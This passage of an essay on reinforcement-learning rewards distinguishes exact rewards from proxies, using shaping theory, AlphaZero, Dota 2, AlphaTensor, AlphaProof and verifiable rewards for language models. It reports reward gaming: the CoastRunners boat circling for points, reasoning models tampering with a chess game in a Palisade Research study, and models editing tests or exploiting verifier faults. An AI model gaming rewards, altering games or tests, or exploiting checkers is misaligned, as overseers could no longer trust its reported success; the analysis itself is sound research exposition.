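Every shaped return is 0.5 lower than the original, so shaping doesn't change how the reward ranks the policies. If the original reward was exact, the shaped one is too, and if the original was a proxy, shaping doesn't improve it. This is true even though someone who saw only the numbers 0.22, −0.35 and 0.2 would probably not guess that the designer wanted the robot to reach the dock.

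Less carefully designed bonuses don't have this property. If the designer added 0.3 for each step forward and subtracted nothing for a step back, going straight to the dock would return 1.47. Stepping forward and back forever would return 0.3/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.58, so the robot would never arrive. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that were not based on potentials. They also proved that any bonus for moving between states that is not based on a potential makes a worse policy look best in some environments. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, like adding a potential-based bonus, doesn't change which policy is best.

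A small mistake in setting the potentials can undo the guarantee. Suppose there is also a trapdoor one step from the start that ends the episode, and the designer leaves its potential at 2. Falling through it would give a return of 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3, more than three times the shaped return for reaching the dock.

By contrast, a poor estimate of how promising a state is does not change the ranking of policies, as long as final states have a potential of 0. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it uses a model that interprets images to help obtain potentials. Learning may still take longer if the model misjudges how close the agent is to its goal.

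Many RL algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state, and correct it with experience. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on these corrections as adding the potentials to the initial Q-values. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent with the shaped reward and an agent with the adjusted initial Q-values also behave identically if they choose actions based only on the differences between Q-values, such as by always taking the action with the highest one.

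The stepping stone in the three-state world shows how much the form of a bonus matters. If it has a potential of 6 and the other two states have 0, with no discounting, the agent gains 6 when it arrives and loses 6 when it leaves, while staying put adds nothing. Cycling still averages 0.99 a step, and staying on the stepping stone still averages −1. The designer can therefore tell the agent that the stepping stone is useful without making it worth staying there.

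### Rewards for a limited learner

Sometimes a designer can do better with a reward that does change the ranking, even if she could write down her objective perfectly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out to explain how rewards might evolve. They started with a fitness function, which gives a score to an agent's whole life, and asked which reward would lead a particular learning agent to the highest fitness. If F(h) is the fitness of a life history h, the optimal reward is

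r_opt = the reward r in R that maximizes the expected value of F(h)

where R is the set of rewards under consideration. The expectation covers the environments in which the agent might live and whatever it does while learning from r in each of them. The score therefore includes all the mistakes that the agent makes before it learns to behave well. If R includes a reward that simply pays out fitness as the agent gains it, the optimal reward can't do worse than that one. Whether another reward does better depends on the agent and its environments.

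Singh and colleagues tested this with an agent that lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, partly divided by walls. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their positions varied between environments. Fitness went up by one each time the agent ate, and drinking added nothing. But a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The agent used Q-learning, a simple algorithm that updates Q-values after every step.

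They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Many led to more eating than any reward based on fitness alone. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, because a meal satisfied it for only one step. The most important part of the reward was therefore the 0.04 difference between being thirsty and not being thirsty while hungry. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. With much larger penalties, the agent spent so much time avoiding thirst that it didn't eat enough.

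This reward is a proxy for fitness by the definition used here. An agent that stays at the water and never eats loses little more than 0.01 per step. An agent that is nearly always thirsty but eats once every thousand steps loses almost 0.05 per step. The first agent therefore gets more reward, although only the second has any fitness.

The proxy still works better because the agent has limited time to learn. A fitness-based reward doesn't increase when the agent drinks, so the agent has to learn from later meals that going to the water was worthwhile. With a penalty for thirst, drinking raises the reward immediately. The link between drinking and eating is the same in every environment, so it can be built into the reward, but the agent still has to learn where the food and water are.

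Even rewards that rank policies the same way can differ in how well an agent learns from them. Among the fitness-based rewards, those that gave a positive number for eating and 0 otherwise did worst. Others gave a small negative number whenever the agent hadn't just eaten, which only shifts and rescales the total over a life of fixed length. But the agent's initial estimates were close to 0, and Singh and colleagues think that negative rewards for its first actions probably made untried actions look better, so it explored more.

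Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that a fitness-based reward would be good enough given enough time in an unchanging environment and an algorithm sure to reach the best policy. They then describe an agent that more time would not have helped. It looked for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. After it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the agent could see it only on reaching it. The agent planned as if what it could currently see was all it needed to know, so it kept expecting food where it had eaten before.

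An agent rewarded only for eating ate about 1.1 worms on average in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60.5. The best reward found gave a little for eating and much more for actions the agent had not taken recently in the same place. With that reward, the agent ate about 409 worms. Potential-based shaping couldn't have achieved this, because it preserves the best policy, and here the agent ate so few worms because it followed the policy that looked best to it.

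Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their work on designers who make mistakes with that of Singh and colleagues, who show why a designer who makes no mistakes might choose a proxy for an agent with limited abilities. When the designer has made a mistake, a better account of what she wants would improve the reward. The designer in Singh and colleagues' work already has a perfect account, and giving it to the agent as its reward would make the results worse.

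These experiments support part of Cannell's picture. If evolution shapes rewards for animals that live short lives and see little of their surroundings, we should expect those rewards to differ from fitness. The experiments show that such rewards can be useful, but they don't show how evolution arrives at them, because the researchers chose the rewards by searching through a list.

### Why we want more than offspring

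Besides slow learning, another possible reason for an evolved drive to differ from fitness is that evolution and the individual have different information. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012), a preliminary economics paper, uses this difference to explain why people care about things like food for their own sake. A rational person who wanted only offspring would still eat, but only as a means to having them. Over many generations, natural selection can build in the fact that fatty food is a good source of energy, but the individual has to find out where today's food is.

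In this model, Nature chooses a person's utility function, meaning what the person wants, and the person then chooses an action. Nature has a signal s about what is good for fitness in general, and the person has a signal t about local conditions. If the person knew both, wanting only offspring would be ideal. But people aren't born knowing all of s, so the wants that Nature gives them have to make up for what they don't know.

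In the simplest version of the model, the person chooses a number x, such as how much effort to put into finding food. Fitness is highest when x equals some unknown best amount. Suppose the two signals are equally reliable, and that s points to 10 and t to 6. The best choice in the light of both is 8. A person who wants only offspring and knows only t will choose 6. Rayo and Robson show that Nature can correct this by adding a second term to the person's utility:

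U = fitness − (x − 10)²

From the person's point of view, expected fitness falls off as (x − 6)², so expected utility is highest at 8, halfway between 6 and 10. The extra term should have more weight when Nature's signal is more reliable relative to the person's. If the person's signal were perfect, the term would disappear and wanting only offspring would be best.

This utility function is a proxy too. If the person learned that the best amount was 6, fitness would be highest at 6, but utility would still be highest at 8. The person would give up some expected offspring to satisfy the other want. Unlike the agents in the grid worlds, this person calculates perfectly and has nothing to learn by trial and error, but lacks information that they have no practical way to get.

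Rayo and Robson illustrate the point with a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers meet many more of them. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so a built-in fear is useful. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and they can judge the local conditions that determine whether they should.

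The model describes what would have been best for hunter-gatherers and doesn't include how those wants evolved. Rayo and Robson note that the arrangement may no longer maximize fitness in modern conditions, and they mention contraception. A desire for sex was never an exact reward for having offspring, but it led to offspring more reliably when people had few ways to have sex without having offspring. Contraception, like the cleaning robot's stronger arm, added an option that the old reward ranks very differently than the objective does.

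## Board games and the exact reward

Byrnes offers AlphaZero as a counterexample, claiming that its reward depends only on the result of the game and that winning is all its programmers wanted. The first claim accurately describes DeepMind's training, but the second needs qualifying because "winning" is less definite than it sounds and people who build game-playing programs want other things too.

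### How a result trains AlphaZero

AlphaZero starts with random play and is given only the rules of the game. For each position, its neural network produces a probability for every move, p, and a number, v, that estimates how the game will end. To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores moves that have a high probability under the network or lead to positions with a high v. In training, the search ran 800 simulations before each move. The share of simulations that started with each possible move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which the program uses to pick its move.

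The reward arrives only when the game is over. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain, the rules then determine an outcome z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term trains the value estimate. If v was 0.2 in some position and that side went on to win, the error is 0.8² = 0.64, and training pushes v upwards. Over many games, the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average result. If similar positions led to 60 wins, 30 draws and 10 losses, that average is 0.5.

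The second term trains the choice of moves, and the result of the game doesn't appear in it. Suppose 600 of the 800 simulations went through one move and 200 through another, while the network gave each a probability of 0.5. The term is then about 0.69, and it reaches its minimum of 0.56 when the network's probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. So the network learns to imitate the search. The result affects the choice of moves indirectly. It improves the value estimates, which improves the search, and the network then learns to imitate the improved search.

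AlphaZero's reward does not count captured pieces. Stockfish, the champion chess program that AlphaZero played 100 times without losing, evaluated positions with features that people had designed, including a value for each piece. AlphaZero used no such features. If an extra rook usually leads to a win, capturing one will raise v, but only because v is AlphaZero's forecast of the result. If the capture leads to defeat, the outcome of −1 lowers the forecast.

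These forecasts can be crude at first. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the training of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero developed, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several battles at once. Captures earned no reward at either stage. The program learns its value estimate and corrects it using the reward, so the two are distinct, even if one could call the estimate a stand-in for the result.

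### Scoring rules and length limits

Even a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss involves a choice, since it values a draw exactly halfway between a win and a loss. This works if the goal is to maximize ordinary tournament points, where a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, because the expected reward is twice the expected points minus one. But it doesn't fit the goal of a player who needs a win in the last round and for whom a draw is as bad as a loss.

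A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. A program playing against itself needs a scoring rule that doesn't depend on agreement. Silver and colleagues point out that the scoring rules people use are not well defined if a game stops before the territory boundaries are settled. They therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor rules, which score any position by counting each side's stones and the empty points that connect only to that side's stones. They used Chinese rules for tournament and evaluation games.

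The two sets of rules can give different results. Suppose some of White's stones are certain to be captured. Players using Chinese rules would normally agree to take them off the board, but under Tromp-Taylor rules they count for White until Black actually captures them. A policy that passes too early could therefore win under the Chinese rules used in testing but lose under the Tromp-Taylor rules used in training. In the workshop paper *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) describes the Go reward as an approximation for this reason, though he adds that most sets of rules give the same result in most cases.

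Training games also need a limit on their length. AlphaGo Zero's games stopped after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, and the program scored the position at that point. For AlphaZero, chess and shogi games that ran too long counted as draws. Suppose a slow policy wins 60 of 100 chess games and draws the rest, but 20 of its wins come after the limit. Those 20 count as draws in training, so its average reward is only 0.4. A faster policy that wins 50 games within the limit and draws the rest gets a higher average reward, 0.5, although the slower policy wins more games of ordinary chess.

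AlphaGo Zero also resigned games that looked lost, to save computation. Its programmers let 10% of the games continue to the end to measure how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and they set the resignation threshold to keep this rate below 5%. Resigning is a legal way to lose at Go, so the reward still recorded the result correctly, but the recorded loss sometimes made a position look worse than it had been.

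By the strict definition used here, AlphaZero's reward is a proxy if the goal is to win at chess without a length limit, and AlphaGo Zero's is a proxy if the goal is to win under Chinese rules. Byrnes's example is therefore slightly less tidy than he made it sound, but it still doesn't support Cannell's claim that a reward stands in for something its designer doesn't know how to specify. The programmers knew the full rules of chess and cut long games short to save time. If the goal were to win at Tromp-Taylor Go within 722 moves, the reward would be exact. Noughts and crosses avoids the problem, since every game ends within nine moves and nobody can dispute the result.

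### Winning by a little or a lot

A reward for winning ignores the margin of victory. In Go, a program that leads by 20 points gets the same reward if it plays moves that lose points and wins by only half a point. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) notes that AlphaGo and its successors play such moves near the end of a game. This is a nuisance for students who want to learn the best move, and for anyone who wants the program to play well in handicap games.

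Suppose one policy wins 95 games in 100 by half a point and loses the other five by 10.5 points. A second policy wins 80 games by 20.5 points and loses 20 by the same amount. Under the usual reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first policy averages 0.9 and the second 0.6. But the first policy's average margin is −0.05 points a game, while the second's is 12.3. So for a teacher who cares about the margin, the usual reward is a proxy.

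She could reward the margin instead, but this may produce a weaker player. Pasqualini and colleagues adapted Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, to learn from the difference in score on a small 9 × 9 board. After 1.4 million training games, it lost 14 of 15 games to one of the researchers, a strong amateur. In several even positions, it tried to increase its lead when it could have won narrowly, and lost as a result. It won 48% of its games against one version of SAI, a program trained on wins and losses, and 15.5% against a stronger version.

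The researchers rewarded the program for its score margin but adopted a new version only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the old one. The margin was therefore a proxy for at least part of what they wanted. This was a single training run on a small board, and the program stopped improving early, so the result doesn't show that learning from scores must fail. KataGo, a strong Go program, combines the chance of winning with a measure of the score.

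In other games, the score margin can be a better guide even for a player who only wants to win. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two ways of guiding a tree search in Carcassonne, a board game in which players score points by laying tiles. With 400 simulations for each search, a player guided by the difference in scores won 93 of 100 games against one guided by wins, draws and losses. Both players planned during play, and neither learned a policy. But the result resembles that of the hungry and thirsty agent, which did better with a penalty for thirst, because the score difference probably provides more information to a limited search than a win, draw or loss does.

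### Aims beyond the game

DeepMind wanted more than a winning program, and presumably would not have used thousands of specialized processors on chess otherwise. DeepMind (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero as a step towards algorithms that could reach superhuman performance without human input. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong.

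DeepMind wanted to show that a program could learn without human games, but that aim does not make AlphaZero's reward a proxy. If it did, Byrnes would be wrong about his main example. An aim of this kind matters only if it would change how someone ranks the policies that training could produce. DeepMind's aim was a reason to choose this kind of training, but it did not change the ranking, because every policy AlphaZero could reach would have been learned without human games, and one that won more often was also a better demonstration.

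Other aims would change the ranking. Silver and colleagues were pleased that AlphaGo Zero had found new strategies that offered insight into the game. If they would have preferred a slightly weaker program that taught people more, then winning was a proxy for the mixture of strength and insight they wanted. Winning is also a proxy for what the teacher who prefers large margins wants. So to show that a reward is a proxy, one has to find two available policies that the designer's further purpose would lead her to rank differently from the reward, not just show that she had such a purpose.

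### Rewarding more than the result

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. In 2019 OpenAI Five, a program trained with RL, beat the world champions. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe a simple objective, which was to find the policy most likely to beat professional players. But they rewarded the program for many other things during training, because a game lasts about 20,000 steps and the final result gives little indication of which steps helped.

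Members of the team who knew the game chose the weights. Winning was worth 5, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6. A hero's death carried a penalty of 1. Killing an enemy hero carried a penalty of 0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, which had their own rewards, and the total would otherwise have been too high. Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% for each ten minutes of play, so after half an hour destroying a barracks was worth about 1.3.

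The program also subtracted the average reward of the opposing team, and it shared some of each hero's reward with the others. With a setting that Berner and colleagues called team spirit, written τ, each hero received

(1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earned 1 and the other four earned nothing, a τ of 0.3 gave that hero 0.76 and each of the others 0.06. With a τ of 1, each hero received 0.2. Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to act for the whole team, which corresponds to a τ of 1, but they started with a lower value because individual credit made basic skills easier to learn.

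This is a proxy reward. It loosely imitates potential-based shaping, but Berner and colleagues say that method's guarantees don't apply. One reason is that a hero who gained gold kept the reward after spending or losing the gold, whereas potential-based shaping would have subtracted it again. A team could therefore collect a lot of reward in a game it lost. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which uses a similar reward for a simpler strategy game, acknowledges that an agent in either system can earn more by doing other useful things than by winning. In the simpler game, a win was worth 10 and each unit of resources harvested was worth 1. For reporting, the researchers also recorded a plain reward for wins, draws and losses.

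Berner and colleagues at OpenAI also tried the exact reward. In a small-scale experiment, they rewarded only the result and trained a program that consistently beat a bot with hand-written rules. The program reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, on a scale where random play was at 0, the bot at about 100, and the version that beat the world champions at 254. That last version had far more training, so the gap between 155 and 254 doesn't measure what the extra rewards contributed. A run of the same small size with the full list of rewards is a better comparison, and it needed much less experience to reach a given level. The program trained only on results was weak in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights later in the game.

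Both programs used reinforcement learning, one with an exact reward and the other with a proxy. Cannell could fairly say that the proxy produced the famous result. But OpenAI chose the proxy to speed up learning. Winning was already clearly defined, and the game showed who had won.

The same choice arises in the strategy game StarCraft. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that a reward for winning worked about as well as a handcrafted one against easy opponents, but relatively poorly against a hard opponent. The game's running score was an unreliable substitute because it didn't always rise with the win rate, and an agent focused on increasing it could miss its best chance to attack the enemy's base.

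### The boat race

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, a player can score highly without finishing the race. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on those points, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

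DeepMind (2020) later used this as an example of reward shaping that changes the best policy. A potential-based bonus would have cancelled out over each lap, but the targets gave more reward on every lap.

People trained both AlphaZero and the boat-racing agent on a number that a game supplied, but the boat race shows that such a reward isn't always exact, so we shouldn't generalize from AlphaZero to every game. Cannell's remark that people often design a game's reward channel as a proxy for some human concept seems right here. But the researchers could have rewarded the finishing position. They used the score because it was already there and they expected it to be close enough. Circling the lagoon is excellent play for someone who only wants the highest possible score.

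Some racing objectives are hard to write down. Mathewson discusses a Sony AI program that beat champion drivers at Gran Turismo. Its designers also wanted it to respect the sport's loosely specified rules of good conduct. They began by rewarding progress round the track, but the agent learned that if an opponent was fast enough, it could follow and collect that reward without risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking. Overtaking was easy to define, but deciding what counts as sporting behaviour is closer to the problem Cannell has in mind.

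### When the agent can do more than move pieces

AlphaZero's reward also relies on limits to what the program can do. In chess, its network assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero before choosing. None of its outputs lets it move twice in a row or edit the position, so checking for checkmate is enough to tell whether it has won in the way its programmers wanted.

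The same check would be less reliable if the agent could run commands on the computer that stored the game, because it might change the position and then deliver a real checkmate on the altered board. This would earn the same reward of 1 as an honest win, although almost anyone who asks for a program that wins at chess means one that wins by playing chess. The ability to run commands would therefore turn an exact reward into a proxy, as the cleaning robot's stronger arm did.

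In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before answering) to beat a chess engine. Some of them sometimes tampered with the game instead. Because Palisade was testing finished models, not training them, the study can't show that training on wins teaches a model to cheat. It does show that capable models sometimes find and use ways to tamper with a game, and a designer who rewarded the recorded result would be rewarding them for doing so.

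The designer could go back to restricting the agent to legal moves, or use a separate program, which the agent can't access, to replay the game from a list of moves and reject any illegal ones. Either fix would make winning an exact reward again, if it worked. So whether "win at chess" is an exact reward depends on the computer as well as on chess.

### Does human judgement make every reward a proxy?

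Mathewson connects rewards with human wishes on the more general ground that rewards come from people. Someone decides what good behaviour is, writes a function that computes it, and calls the training a success if the result looks intelligent. He applies this to Go, Dota 2 and Cart Pole. Cart Pole is a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns more the longer the pole stays up. He describes writing such a function as one way to build an "agent-facing proxy of human preference".

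This is largely right as an account of how engineers obtain rewards, but it doesn't follow that every reward is a proxy in the sense that matters to the dispute. Mathewson's phrase concerns the relation between a preference in someone's head and a function in a computer. Those are different things, but the function can still rank every policy as the preference does. If someone wants the pole to stay up as long as possible, counting the seconds it stays up ranks policies exactly as she would. The count would leave something out if she also disliked jerky movements.

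Chess is an even clearer case, because people invented what the reward measures. They decided that checkmate wins, and there is no deeper fact about who won that their rule could get wrong. The result would be a proxy for a programmer who wanted to measure skill, since the better player sometimes loses. But AlphaZero's programmers could want it to win, even if the inventors of chess wanted a test of skill.

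If we called every preference written in code a proxy, we could no longer use the word to distinguish the result of a chess game from the points in CoastRunners.

Mathewson allows that agents might one day design rewards for each other, and he thinks that some form of reinforcement learning probably existed before humans did, so he doesn't claim that the connection with people is part of the definition of RL. His main concern is practical. Researchers have been able to write rewards by hand because they have mostly worked in environments that people also programmed, where the code can look up who has won or how far the pole has tilted. "But, we do not program the world", he writes, and he doubts that RL will work there if someone has to write a reward for every new task first.

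## Exact rewards outside games

Researchers have used exact or nearly exact rewards outside games to train programs that find new algorithms and prove difficult theorems. This weakens Cannell's reply to the AlphaZero example, that a reward identical to its objective is "hardly an interesting case". The reply is more convincing for tasks such as improving someone's health, where no computer can check the result directly.

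### Counting multiplications

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices (square grids of numbers) by the usual method takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that needs only seven. This saves time on large matrices because the method also works when each entry is a large block of numbers, and multiplying two blocks takes much longer than adding them.

AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero, searches for methods of this kind. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a game for one player. The game starts from a three-dimensional array of 0s and 1s, T, which records the products that the answer has to contain. On each move the player writes down three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The first two give sums of entries from each matrix to multiply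 together, and w gives the places in the answer where the product belongs. The game then subtracts that move's contribution from the array. If nothing but zeros remains after R moves, then

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

where u⊗v⊗w is the array whose entry at position (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ. The moves then make up a correct method that uses R multiplications.

Each move earns a reward of −1, so a method with 47 multiplications scores −47 and one with 49 scores −49. The number of moves is limited. An unfinished game receives a further penalty, based on a number of additional multiplications that would certainly be enough to complete the method, so AlphaTensor gains nothing by reaching the limit without finishing.

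AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Strassen's method applied twice needs 49, and nobody had improved on that in about 50 years. When the new method is applied repeatedly to N × N matrices, the work grows as about N^2.778 instead of N^2.807. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

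The reward depends on whether a method is correct and how many multiplications it uses. If someone wants a correct method with as few multiplications as possible, this reward ranks any two finished methods exactly as they would.

By the strict definition, the score is exact for comparing methods but not for comparing policies, because RL ranks policies by their average return. Suppose one policy finds a method with 49 multiplications in every game, while another finds one with 50 in 999 games out of 1,000 and one with 47 in the remaining game. The first averages −49 and the second −49.997, so RL ranks the first higher. But the researchers would prefer the second, because they only have to find the better method once. Fawzi and colleagues allowed for this in the search, which used a deliberately optimistic estimate of each position's value instead of the average. As with the scoring rules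 in Go, the researchers could say precisely how the average differed from their objective.

A programmer might instead want matrix multiplication to run quickly on a particular chip. The number of multiplications is then a proxy, because additions and the movement of data also take time. For this purpose Fawzi and colleagues changed the reward to

r′ = r + λb

where r is the original reward, b is minus the measured running time, and λ sets how much speed counts. The program received b only at the end of a game, after finding a correct method. Some of the resulting methods used as many multiplications as Strassen's and more additions, but ran faster because the software could combine their operations efficiently. *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, a short summary of the work, gives a gain of 8.5% over the usual implementation on an Nvidia V100 chip and 10.3% on a Google TPU. Methods tuned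 for one chip did less well on the other.

Neither reward included energy use or numerical stability (how badly rounding errors build up). Someone who cares about those would need to add them, but an engineer can measure both.

### Proofs and the statements they prove

In the proof assistant Lean, a user builds a proof from steps called tactics, and a core program called the kernel checks the result. DeepMind's AlphaProof learns to choose the tactics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes each attempt at a proof as an RL problem. The state consists of what AlphaProof may assume and what it still has to prove, and each tactic earns a reward of −1. The attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or AlphaProof reaches its computation limit.

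While AlphaProof is working on one part of a proof, the software temporarily closes the other parts with a placeholder that Lean accepts without proof. A finished proof that still relied on the placeholder would be worthless, so Hubert and colleagues run every completed proof through the standard version of Lean and confirm that it depends only on Lean's three built-in axioms. Lean's kernel could still have a fault. If AlphaProof could reach such a fault with its tactics, it could "prove" false statements, and the reward would then be only a proxy for what someone who wanted true statements was after.

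The reward also measures more than whether a proof exists. When a tactic splits a problem into separate parts, the return counts only the longest part. After the split, a proof with two parts of five tactics each therefore scores better than a proof with parts of seven and one, although the first uses ten tactics and the second uses eight. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the program to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. If someone wants the fewest tactics, the rule is a proxy for that goal. It also expresses a preference that someone who wants any valid proof doesn't have. But the network learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted, so the preference for balanced proofs can't lead it to imitate an invalid one.

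A more serious gap can arise before the proof begins, if a question is translated incorrectly from ordinary language into Lean. To get enough training problems, Hubert and colleagues used a language model to turn about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, often with several versions of the same problem. Lean experts judged its translations of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, and 50 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They found 60% of the IMO translations and 64% of the Putnam translations correct. The model correctly translated 81.3% of the IMO algebra problems but only 33.3% of the IMO combinatorics problems.

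Small details can spoil a translation into Lean. Lean's natural numbers begin at 0, and subtraction stops there, so 0 − 1 is 0. The claim that n − 1 is always less than n is true of the integers but false of Lean's natural numbers, because it fails when n is 0. A program that disproves the Lean version has done its task correctly, but the person who asked about integers has the wrong answer.

Bad translations do little harm in training. AlphaProof receives each statement with a random instruction to prove or disprove it, and a badly translated statement is still a definite problem whose solution Lean can check. If the designer's objective at this stage is skill at proving or disproving Lean statements, a proof of an unintended statement is as good as any other, although the program would learn little from a collection full of trivial mistakes.

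The translation matters when someone wants the answer to a particular question, so experts translated the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 IMO by hand. Some of these asked for an answer as well as a proof. For those, a language model suggested hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, including the hardest in the competition, after two to three days of further training on each.

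This is a second clear exception to Cannell's remark, since few people would call the IMO uninteresting. But the objective is different in research, where mathematicians must also decide which concepts to introduce and which theorems are worth proving. Hubert and colleagues describe mathematical taste as an open research question. Lean accepts proofs of tedious identities as well as deep theorems, so acceptance would be only a proxy for good mathematics.

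### Checking a language model's answers

Developers use the same general idea to train language models on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check. In a common version the training goes as follows:

1. The developers choose a question with a known answer.
2. The model writes several attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
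4. The learning algorithm makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.
5. The process repeats with many other questions.

If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

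The program in step 3 checks only the final answer, but step 4 reinforces everything the model wrote before it. Suppose the question is to simplify 16/64. One attempt divides the top and bottom by 16, while another wrongly crosses out the two 6s. Both get 1/4 and receive a reward of 1. As Hubert and colleagues point out, rigorously checking the reasoning of language models is still a research problem, and comparing final answers with known solutions doesn't solve it.

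How much this matters depends on the other training questions. Crossing out the shared digit also works for 19/95 and 26/65, so a model trained only on fractions like these would get as much reward with the bad method as with the good one. But the bad method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the answer is 1/3. On a wide range of fractions the good method gets more reward, even though nobody checks the working. A student who wanted an explanation she could trust would still have reason to complain about a model that reached the right answer by luck.

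A wrong answer and an admission of ignorance also get the same reward, 0. On a question with four choices, a model that guesses at random earns 0.25 on average. That reward may be exactly right for a quiz player, who loses nothing by guessing, but it is a proxy for what a doctor wants if the doctor would much rather hear "I don't know" than a confident mistake.

Even when the final answer is all that anyone wants, the program that checks it can make mistakes. Some mistakes matter much less than others. Suppose it rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, and these shares are the same for every policy. A policy that is right with probability p then has an expected reward of

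(1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

As long as a and b add up to less than 1, the average reward rises with p, so the faulty check ranks policies by how often they are right, just as a perfect check would. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, a policy that is right half the time averages 0.45 and one that is right 60% of the time averages 0.52. The faulty check shrinks the gap between them from 0.1 to 0.07, so training may need more attempts to distinguish them, but the reward is still exact for someone who wants as many right answers as possible.

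The result is different if the mistakes depend on how the model answers. For example, a program might recognize decimals but not fractions. If one policy is right 60% of the time but writes half of its right answers as fractions, its average reward is 0.3. Another policy that is right only 50% of the time but always writes decimals averages 0.5, so the less accurate policy gets the higher reward. Training would probably overcome this fault, because the model could learn to write decimals. A fault that accepts a certain kind of wrong answer is more dangerous, because training will make that kind of answer more common.

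A low error rate measured before training is therefore only limited reassurance. If 1% of wrong answers pass and those answers have nothing in common, the model has little to exploit. But if they all end with the same phrase, the model may learn to end every answer that way, which will raise the error rate.

Computer programs are harder to check than numerical answers, because a program has to work on inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose the task is to write a function that identifies leap years, and the tests are 2023, 2024 and 2025. A function that accepts every year divisible by four passes all three, but is wrong about 2100. Adding 2100 to the tests catches this mistake, but not a function that stores the right answer for each tested year. Tests can also reject a correct program, for example if one of them expects an error message with wording that the task never mentioned.

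So Byrnes was too generous when he listed programming problems with automatic tests among the areas of perfect judgment. The tests give an accurate result for the inputs they cover, but people usually want a program that works on all the others too. If the model can edit the tests, passing them is an even less reliable sign that the program works, as with the chess program that has access to the computer that stores the game.

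A proof about a program can cover every possible input. Programmers have used proof assistants to verify some critical software, and Hubert and colleagues mention the example of CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. But somebody first has to write a formal description of what the software should do, and that description can leave something out, just as a translated mathematics problem can. The method is more helpful for programs whose purpose people can describe precisely, such as compilers, than for programs that are supposed to be pleasant to use.

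### Signals from the world

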